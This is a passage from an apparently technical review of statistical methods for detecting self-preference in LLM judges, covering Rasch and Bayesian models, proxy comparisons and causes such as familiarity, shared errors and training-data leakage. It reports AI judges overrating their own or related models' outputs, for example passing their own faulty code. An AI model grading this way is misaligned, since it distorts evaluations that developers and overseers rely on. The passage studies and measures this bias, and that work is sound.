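The many-facet model described the Brazilian data poorly, with infit values between 0.11 and 0.78. Judges scored all five criteria in one reply, and a general impression of the essay seems to have influenced every score. The model treats the five scores as independent evidence, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only descriptively and checked the results against simple averages, which ranked the judges in the same order of severity.

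Differences in judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in total scores, and interactions between judges and individual essays for another 14.3%. Anchoring, which subtracts each judge's average offset as estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because a constant offset can't correct judge-by-essay interactions, and the human scores contain errors too.

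Two preregistered hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli expected that adjusting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores, but none of the changes in rank was larger than chance could explain. Sunkavalli also expected that a new version of a model could become harsher or more lenient without any change in its agreement with humans. Severity changed in all five comparisons between versions, including a 133-point drop in scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but agreement also clearly changed in four. An anchor for one version of a judge is therefore unreliable for the next. It may also be unreliable under a new rubric, since paraphrasing the English instructions changed the order of severity considerably.

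People also wrote these essays. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, written by 16 summarisation systems and rated by eight people. Seventeen small open-weight models rated the same summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

Cong and colleagues fitted one many-facet model to the human ratings and another to the LLM ratings. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. To measure how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, after accounting for quality and severity, they averaged the size of the residuals. The correlation between humans and LLMs on this measure of difficulty was only 0.09. Restricting the comparison to expert humans and the larger LLMs raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty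 remained 0.09. LLMs can therefore rank texts much as experts do even when different cases are hard for them to judge.

The model had no term for interactions between raters and summarisation systems. If one LLM judge favoured a particular system, part of that effect would end up in the residuals, mixed with noise. The overall fit looked good because the residuals varied about as much as expected, but this doesn't rule out such favouritism.

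### Must the data fit the model?

The many-facet model gives every grader the same slope. If one AI model is a logit better than another, its log-odds of a higher score are one logit greater, whichever grader scores them. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), calls this measurement invariance and considers it the main advantage of Rasch models. When the data fit the model, estimates of quality do not depend on which graders gave the scores, apart from random error.

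Followers of Rasch therefore treat misfit as a fault in the data. In their view, scores that don't fit are "giving a distorted picture of the latent variable" (Winsteps). Sachdeva and Boudol agree that misfit is information about the items, the raters or the concept, and not a reason to change the model. An evaluator who follows this advice would rewrite the rubric or replace the judge.

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, argue that the model should give each rater a consistency parameter, which works like a slope, and a separate set of thresholds. Raters differ in how consistently they give similar work similar scores, and some overuse a few points on the scale. Ignoring these differences makes estimates of ability less accurate, especially when the raters are diverse. Uto and Ueno use Bayesian estimation because the usual maximum-likelihood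 method tends to be unstable with so many parameters.

A strict Rasch analysis has no slopes, so a judge that barely separates the models, such as Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, would appear to favour weak ones. For detecting favouritism, this drawback outweighs the benefit of invariance. Replacing the judge is still the better remedy when it can't tell good answers from bad.

Both the standard model and a version with slopes can also overstate how much information additional graders provide. Either model would treat 50 graders' scores of a single answer as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the AI system's quality. The hierarchical rater model of Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) instead gives each answer its own unobserved category, and gives each rater a severity and a consistency in reporting that category.

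Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, combine several of these extensions. Their model has slopes for raters and items, a term for how each subject does on each item, and a term for each rater's bias towards each subject. They tested it on human raters, and it assumes that no rater is also a subject. That assumption fails when language models grade one another, so an evaluator would need to add a separate term for self-preference.

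### Bayesian ordinal regression

The UK AI Security Institute's framework, by Dubois and colleagues, was designed for AI evaluations. It places each graded answer on a continuous scale, which a series of cutpoints divides into scores. The position of an answer is

intercept + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model term.

The log-odds of a score of j or lower equal cutpoint j minus this position. The many-facet model compares a 7 with a 6, whereas this model compares all scores of 7 or more with all scores of 6 or less. With pass/fail grading, the two models are the same.

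A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution of plausible values for each effect and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. In this framework, the priors for grader-by-model terms have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The posterior gives a range of plausible values for each term and for any comparison between terms.

The grader-by-model terms do not have to sum to zero here, so only the priors separate a grader's overall effect from a shift in all its grader-by-model terms. This makes individual terms hard to interpret. The data do determine the difference of differences, which is how much the gap between two models changes from one grader to another, so an evaluator should report the posterior for that contrast.

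Dubois and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fictional researcher and simulated scores. In the example on self-preference, one human and two LLM judges score two models, and each LLM judge comes from the same family as one of the models. Adding the grader-by-model terms improved the predictions slightly. The estimates suggested self-preference, but their intervals partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion would need more data. Because the scores are simulated, the example provides no evidence about real judges.

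The framework can also support the conclusion that a bias is too small to matter. The analyst chooses a range of negligible effects in advance, such as −0.18 to 0.18 logits, and checks whether the whole posterior interval lies inside it. At a pass rate near 50%, 0.18 logits is about 4.5 percentage points. A non-significant result can't support this conclusion, because there may be too little data to detect a bias.

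### Partial pooling

Partial pooling shrinks estimates toward their group's mean, and shrinks them more when the group varies less. Dubois and colleagues partially pool the graders' severities but not the grader-by-model terms, whose priors have a fixed width.

The difference matters when data are scarce. If an interaction is estimated at 0.40 logits with a standard error of 0.21, and interactions across the panel have a standard deviation of 0.2, pooling shrinks the estimate to 0.19. The fixed prior with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks it only to 0.38. With dozens of grader-by-model pairs, weak shrinkage leaves more chance results that look like favouritism.

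Mignemi and colleagues pool the interactions by modeling each rater's biases as draws from a normal distribution specific to that rater, whose width they estimate. A wide distribution means the rater treats subjects inconsistently. For small panels of about five raters, they advise against also pooling the raters' own parameters, because so few raters provide little information about the population they come from.

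The model should let self-preference vary between judges, because the average can be near zero even when some judges favour their own outputs and others disfavour theirs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten LLM judges rated selections made by language models, including their own. An analysis with a separate self-preference effect for each judge found no significant average effect on any quality dimension, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63.

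### What each method assumes and returns

| Method | Steps on the scale | Differences in scale use | What it returns about favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | Equal | Counted as interaction | A value in score points for each grader and model |
| Fixed effects with slopes | Equal | One slope per grader | What remains after the slope correction |
| Generalizability theory | Equal | Counted as interaction | The overall size of the interaction, but not who favours whom |
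| Many-facet Rasch | Estimated | No slopes, though thresholds can vary by grader | A value in logits with a standard error, plus fit statistics |
| Mignemi and colleagues' model | Estimated | Slopes and thresholds for each rater | A pooled bias for each rater and subject |
| Dubois and colleagues' model | Estimated | Counted as interaction | A posterior distribution for any contrast |

The choice of scale can change which judge appears most biased. The table below expresses each MT-Bench average from Zhu and colleagues as a share of the range from 1 to 10, converts that share to log-odds, and repeats the earlier calculations. This is only a rough substitute for an ordinal model, which would need the individual scores.

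| Judge | Own-model interaction, points | Own-model interaction, logits | After slope correction, points | After slope correction, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.35 | +1.10 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| GPT | +0.61 | +0.34 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Claude | +0.33 | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Llama | +0.27 | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Qwen | +1.15 | +0.83 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

Before the slope correction, Qwen has the largest interaction in points and Gemini has the largest in logits. After the correction, GPT has the largest on both scales. The Gemini judge's result is sensitive to small changes because its average for its own model, 9.88, is close to the maximum. If that average were 9.83, the judge's interaction would be +0.87 logits before the slope correction and +0.19 after it.

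## Measuring whether LLM judges favour their own models

The GPT judge's tilt towards GPT-5.2 remains after the slope correction on both scales, but that alone does not show bias. GPT-5.2's answers may have had a merit that the other four judges missed, which would produce the same table. To tell overrating from better judgment, an evaluator needs a standard of quality that does not come from the judge under test, and researchers have used four such standards.

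| Standard | What counts as self-preference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | The judge scores its own outputs above others with the same expert rating | Experts disagree and have tastes of their own |
| Other judges | The judge favours its own outputs more than other judges do, after removing severity | Judges can share an error |
| Checkable answers | The judge accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers | Some errors are harder to spot than others |
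| A matched comparison model | The judge votes for its own wrong answer more often than for another model's wrong answer to the same question | Two wrong answers may not be equally bad |

### Regression on expert ratings

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services use human ratings as the standard. They model a judge's score for an output as

baseline + judge's leniency + slope × human score + own-model term + family term + dimension effect + error.

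Leniency is severity with the sign reversed. The slope is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point. The own-model term is the extra score a judge gives its own output compared with another output that people rated equally highly. The family term applies when a judge scores a sibling model's output, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores Claude 2, but not when it scores its own, so the two terms don't overlap. The dimension effect accounts for criteria, such as conciseness, on which all judges score higher or lower than people do.

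Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the own-model term is 0.25. If people rate both the judge's own output and another model's at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If people instead rate the judge's own output at only 0.2 and the other still at 0.5, the judge gives them 0.41 and 0.40, and someone who saw only those scores would call the judge neutral.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six dimensions, and the nine models then judged the same answers. The data are from November 2024.

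GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive own-model terms. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had terms near zero, and Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative one, mostly because it marked down its own outputs on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models, was also about 0.02.

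The human ratings are the weak point. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.47 by dimension. Alpha can be low despite this agreement because it corrects for chance, and raters would often agree by chance when most outputs received high ratings. The ratings are therefore little help in judging which of two good outputs is better.

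That noise can create self-preference where there is none. If only a share r of the variance in the human scores reflects real quality, the regression underestimates the slope, and the own-model term absorbs the difference. It shifts by

true slope × (1 − r) × (quality of the judge's own outputs − quality of the others).

If the slope is 0.8, r is 0.5 and the quality gap is 0.05, the shift is 0.02, which is as large as the reported effects. This shift would make strong models seem to favour themselves and weak models seem to mark themselves down. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo does not.

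Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among raters can inflate their estimates. They repeated the analysis with a different reference, the average score from LLM judges of one family, which they used only for judges and outputs from the other families. The results were similar, and they held when the analysis controlled for length or treated scores as ordered categories. The analysis still assumes that judges and people otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge favours long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression can count that preference as self-preference.

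### Other judges as the standard

Expert ratings are expensive, so most studies compare a judge with other judges. Awuni and colleagues measured family preference this way. They used two sizes of model from each of four families, and no judge saw its own outputs. On 194 prompts, four judges compared all six pairings of the families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

A judge's severity can't distort this comparison because every judge's support for the four families adds up to the same total. If the Gemma judge supports Gemma more than the other judges do, the difference must be an interaction.

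| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

(Llama's lift differs slightly from what the rounded figures beside it give.) The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. All four lifts are positive, including Yi's, which the simpler within-judge contrast did not show.

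A lift is still measured relative to the rest of the panel, and removing the Qwen judge reduces the average to 3.7 points. Awuni and colleagues therefore used human verdicts as a second standard. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. If judges favoured their own family because its answers were better, adding the human verdict to the regression should have shrunk the same-family coefficient, but it rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 log-odds. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, so finer differences in quality could still explain part of the lift.

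The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The study scored those cases as ties, which dilutes any family preference. Among the consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but this is not a corrected estimate because some judges contribute far more consistent verdicts than others.

Results differ in other panels. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared judges on the same family's outputs. The Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 points, but the Qwen judge scored its family's smaller models 2.78 points lower than the other judges did. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other three judges, a difference well within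 chance. The large interactions in that panel involved another model's summaries, so a check for self-preference alone would have missed them. GPT-4o mini rated Qwen3 235B at least 13 points above the consensus, and GPT-OSS-120b rated the same model at least 10 points below it.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, seems to combine human and LLM standards. It takes a judge's excess preference for a related model over the human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points on this measure, GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o mini's by 5.3, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7.6. If both excesses are simple differences from the same labels, however, the labels cancel:

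(judge − humans) − (control judges − humans) = judge − control judges.

The result is then a comparison with other judges, and a bias that the control judges share would not show up in it.

### Checkable answers

When a program fails a test, a judge that passes it has made a mistake, and researchers can simply count such mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did so for rubric grading, where the judge gives a yes or no on one criterion at a time. Twelve models answered the same tasks and judged all the answers. For each judge, the study looked only at criteria an answer had failed and measured how often the judge passed it anyway. The self-preference ratio is

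false-pass rate for the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' answers.

Dividing by the rate for unrelated models corrects for a judge's general leniency, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench runs tests on code. HealthBench, discussed below, has no answer key.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
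|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed (38%), against an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, which gives its ratio of 20. On IFEval, GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria, so its ratio of 1.47 has an interval from 0.48 to 2.53 and could easily be due to chance.

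Part of the 20 reflects the kind of mistakes GPT-5 makes. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its bugs are subtle and any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio dropped to between 5 and 12, which is still large. Shared misreadings could raise GPT-5's score even without favouritism. A judge that misreads a problem in the same way as the program's author will accept the program, and GPT-5 is the judge most likely to misread a problem the way GPT-5 did when writing the program.

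HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. GPT-5 overrated its own answers and was over 50% more likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick underrated its own answers. A regression that estimated a single self-preference effect across all twelve judges found it indistinguishable from zero. The judges that favoured themselves cancelled out those that did the opposite, so the pooled estimate hid the self-preference of individual judges such as GPT-5.

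The size of the measured bias also depends on the choice of reference, and for judges with ratios near 1, so does its direction. Each family has a vote in the majority, which hides some of its bias. When the study left out the judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Restricting the comparison to models of similar quality instead lowered GPT-5's ratio to 1.38 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.90 to 1.13.

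The study also reports that, on benchmark scores, the GPT-5 judge scored its own model 4.6 points out of 100 above the reference after subtracting its average leniency, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points above. In the same published matrix, the other eleven judges scored GPT-5 an average of 4.5 points below the reference, relative to their own leniency, so the gap between GPT-5's judgment of itself and theirs is 9.2 points. Much of that 4.5-point shortfall arises because lenient judges overlook failures, which raises the scores of weak models more than GPT-5's because weak models fail more often. Correcting for the GPT-5 judge's own slope only reduces its tilt relative to the reference from +4.6 to +4.3.

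### A matched comparison model

A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell a wrong solution from a right one, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook this weakness for self-preference.

The test starts with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's. It measures the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. It then replaces that answer with a proxy, which is another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and measures the probability that the judge votes for the proxy. Everything else stays the same. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference, because the judge has no answer of its own to prefer in the proxy comparison.

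On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time. This differed from the proxy by only 0.3 points, so it voted for other models' wrong answers at almost the same rate. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, which was 23.3 points above the proxy.

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the methods of four earlier papers, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 10.4% of the self-preference those methods measure remained after the comparison, and about half of the individual results stayed statistically significant. The largest remaining effects were mostly in bigger models, notably the Qwen 2.5 series. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo instead preferred the proxies' inferior news summaries to their own, by about 18 to 23 points.

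The 10.4% needs care because the original measure counts every vote a judge gives its own wrong answer as bias, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%. The figure therefore can't be used to discount the lift that Awuni and colleagues found, because they compared judges on the same candidates. It also can't be used to discount the ratios from Pombal and colleagues, which already divide by the judge's errors on other models' answers.

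The general leniency that the proxy removes can still distort a leaderboard, even though it isn't self-preference. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and also 40% of wrong ones, regardless of author. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 88%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Scores rise less steeply with accuracy, which helps weaker models whether or not one of them is the judge.

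The matching is imperfect because two answers that both lose to the reference may not be equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent but noisier results when they used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Strong models also give few wrong answers, so the 20-point remainder for Qwen 2.5 72B on a set of mathematics problems is based on just 20 of them. If a proxy comes from the judge's own family, subtracting it also removes family preference. Most of the models date from 2024, well before GPT-5, which had the largest ratio on code.

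### Bias or correct recognition

A model that writes the best answers should prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, largely because their answers were better. It also found that stronger models were wrong less often, but were more inclined to favour themselves when they were wrong.

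Roytburg and colleagues separate the two parts with a formula. A judge's net bias is how often it votes for its own answers minus how often they deserve to win, and this equals

unearned credit − unrecognised merit.

Suppose a judge's own answers deserve to win 80% of comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 90% of the comparisons it should win and 40% of those it should lose. It therefore wrongly picks its own answer in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all comparisons and wrongly picks the other answer in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. These errors cancel, so its overall win rate is the correct 80%. The individual errors still matter when the verdicts are used to train another model or to decide which answers reach a user.

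The disagreement is partly about what "bias" should mean. Roytburg and colleagues count a judge as biased only if it treats its own inferior answer better than a similar one from another model. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the judge's errors, of any kind, raise its own model's score relative to others. Misreadings shared by the judge and the model it grades would do that even if the judge had no preference for its own model. On this broader view, the results of Pombal and colleagues are a problem for evaluations whatever their cause.

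On open-ended tasks, whether a judge overrates its own model's answers may depend on whose taste is used as the standard. A developer that trains a model to write in a certain way may also train it to rate that way of writing highly. If experts' ratings differ from the model's, the evaluator can call the difference bias relative to those experts. Even this bias is hard to establish if the experts disagree among themselves, as the raters in *Play Favorites* often did.

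The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that judges that reason at length before the verdict favour their own wrong answers less. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the proxy comparison, and Qwen judges appeared to favour themselves more when they reasoned. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval and saw no reduction in self-preference.

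### Estimates on models from 2026

Ansari and colleagues tested the eight newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on physicians' questions. As judges, all eight ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Even judges whose answers ranked among the worst did this, so answer quality can't fully explain it. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

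Rank bias can be hard to interpret when a judge's own model is among the best. If a judge always ranks its own answers first and outside judges rank them second on average, the rank bias is one position and can't be larger, because no rank is higher than first. A strict ranking also turns even a tiny preference between near-equal answers into a full position. Comparing scores instead would make the measure depend on the judge's severity again. All these comparisons use other LLMs as the standard, so the study can't show which judges physicians would agree with.

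*GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate customer-service-style agents with simulated users, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges. Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the judges (Opus 4.8's score minus GPT-5.5's) was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. With only two judges, this difference can't show which one is biased. Their rankings of the agents still correlated at 0.92.

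GPT-5.4, the judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026), shows no sign of favouring its own developer's models. The benchmark tests whether agents know when not to act. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% under GPT-5.4, 51.2% under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% under the open-weight GLM-5. These raw scores also depend on how strict each judge is, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses, more than either of the other two judges, so a large bias is unlikely. The benchmark's task has fairly definite right answers, unlike a physician's open question.

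The grading instructions can also change the estimate. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open-weight models recommend diabetes treatment for synthetic patients and score one another from 0 to 100. Gemma-4 scored its own recommendations 0.89 points above the others' without a rubric, but 4.38 points below them with a detailed rubric for each patient. GLM-5 favoured its own under both conditions. These differences between a judge's scores for itself and for others partly reflect the quality of the recommendations. The rubric also lowered Gemma-4's standing relative to Qwen-3.5 across the judges as a group, so the reversal could reflect faults that the rubric exposed rather than a change in how much Gemma-4 favours its own work.

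## What explains the interaction

Self-preference may account for very little of the grader-by-model interaction. In Anand's data, it explains between 0.8% and 4.8% of the interaction variance.

Self-preference could be substantial where it occurs despite those low percentages, because it can affect only a few cells. The table of 42 systems and nine judges has 378 cells. Each model appears as three systems, so at most 27 cells can hold a judge's scores for its own model. If all 27 do, the percentages correspond to an average self-preference in those cells of very roughly 0.35 to 0.9 standard deviations of the interaction. The same self-preference would explain a much larger share of the interaction in a five-by-five table where every judge is also an evaluated model, because judges would be scoring their own models in a fifth of the cells.

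### Testing a named cause

To test a possible cause of the interaction, an analyst assigns each grader-model pair a value for it, such as how similar the two are. The analyst then double-centres these values and regresses the interactions on them. The resulting drop in the interaction sum of squares is the amount the cause explains. A property that is the same for every grader, such as the length of a model's answers, becomes zero after double-centring, so it can't explain any interaction by itself.

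In the MT-Bench averages from Zhu and colleagues, the simplest predictor of the interaction is whether a judge is scoring its own model. Self-scoring is associated with an extra 0.68 points after accounting for each judge's leniency and each model's overall quality. This predictor explains 36% of the interaction sum of squares, compared with about 6% on average for a random predictor.

However, if the analyst first fits a slope for each judge, the coefficient falls to 0.20 points and the own-model predictor accounts for only another 2%. Nearly all of the 36% could therefore belong to either explanation. The Qwen judge, with its flat slope and weak model, causes most of this overlap. When predictors overlap, their shares can't be added, and each share depends on what else is in the regression.

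### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low for predictable text. A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own outputs. If judges favour predictable text, they will therefore favour their own answers, even without recognising them.

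Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen between two answers. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference of eight judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

Most of the open-weight judges favoured low-perplexity answers, several more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. But Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

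Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family because they assign those answers a higher probability. This preference averaged 6.7 percentage points in their panel. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other families, so the judge assigned their tokens about twice the probability on average. Controlling for answer quality, length and general similarity of style did not reduce the same-family coefficient. Adding the difference in likelihood between the two answers cut it by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 log-odds, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

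This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Likelihood and family are closely related, so likelihood may stand in for something else that models in a family share. For example, shared training data could lead a judge both to predict a style of answer well and to prefer it. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the quality controls missed. In a logistic regression, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other predictors, so the reduction isn't a share of the effect. A direct test would vary how predictable the same answer is without changing its quality.

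Pombal and colleagues have some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted outputs into quarters by how predictable the outputs were to that judge. In the most predictable quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own faulty code as unrelated models' faulty code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratios in that quarter were 0.94 for instruction-following and 1.03 for medical conversations, so little or no self-preference remained on those tasks. This control is loose because outputs within a quarter still differ in predictability.

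### Similar errors

Judges tend to accept errors they would have made themselves, as GPT-5 may have done with its own code. This can favour any model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, including one from another developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure such similarity with multiple-choice questions. Their measure, called CAPA, is

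(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Correcting for it matters because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5.3%, so chance agreement is 0.413. If they actually agree on 60% of questions, their similarity is (0.600 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.32.

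Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of hard problems in 14 fields, both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

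Judges' scores for models correlated with their similarity to those models, at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models score well and also resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Similarity therefore explained between 12% and 42% of the variation in a judge's scores that accuracy did not explain.

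Those figures are not shares of the interaction, because the study analysed each judge separately. If the nine judges resemble one another, a model that is similar to one will be similar to the rest and may get inflated scores from all of them, which would look like quality in a grading table. To isolate the interaction, an analyst would have to check whether judges more similar to a given model score it higher than less similar judges do.

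This distinction may become more important because Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, judges could disagree less while sharing more errors.

### Shared training data

Developers often train a model (the student) on answers written by another developer's model. The student can pick up the writer's habits, and a judge related to the writer may then favour the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

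The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. If two students are equally strong, a score of 20% means each wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
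| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own students in most pairs, but every large score involves Gemini. The GPT-4o and Llama judges may prefer similar answers, or only the Gemini judge may be biased. Each score comes from two judges and two students, so, as with any two-by-two table, it cannot distinguish these explanations.

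More distant relationships between judge and student also affected the score. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score stayed near 20% when an earlier student, rather than the judge, had written the training data. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close sibling of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge was an older sibling, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

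The judges favoured their own students without reliably recognising their answers. When asked whether an answer came from one of their students, they did about as well as random guessing or worse. But the teachers had left detectable traces in the answers, because a small classifier could identify which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. With a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their original style lowered the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their original formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

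Own-model and family predictors would miss this cause, because a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers is not in GPT-4o's family. Analysts often can't add a predictor for it, since most developers do not disclose their training data.

### Knowing who wrote the answer

Judges may also respond to authorship itself. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether outputs were their own. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise. Recognition may cause favouritism, but the same pattern would appear if judges tended to label good-looking code as their own.

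*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* separates authorship from writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. Each constraint was a single prewritten sentence, such as an event or a character, so the selections contained none of the model's own prose. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

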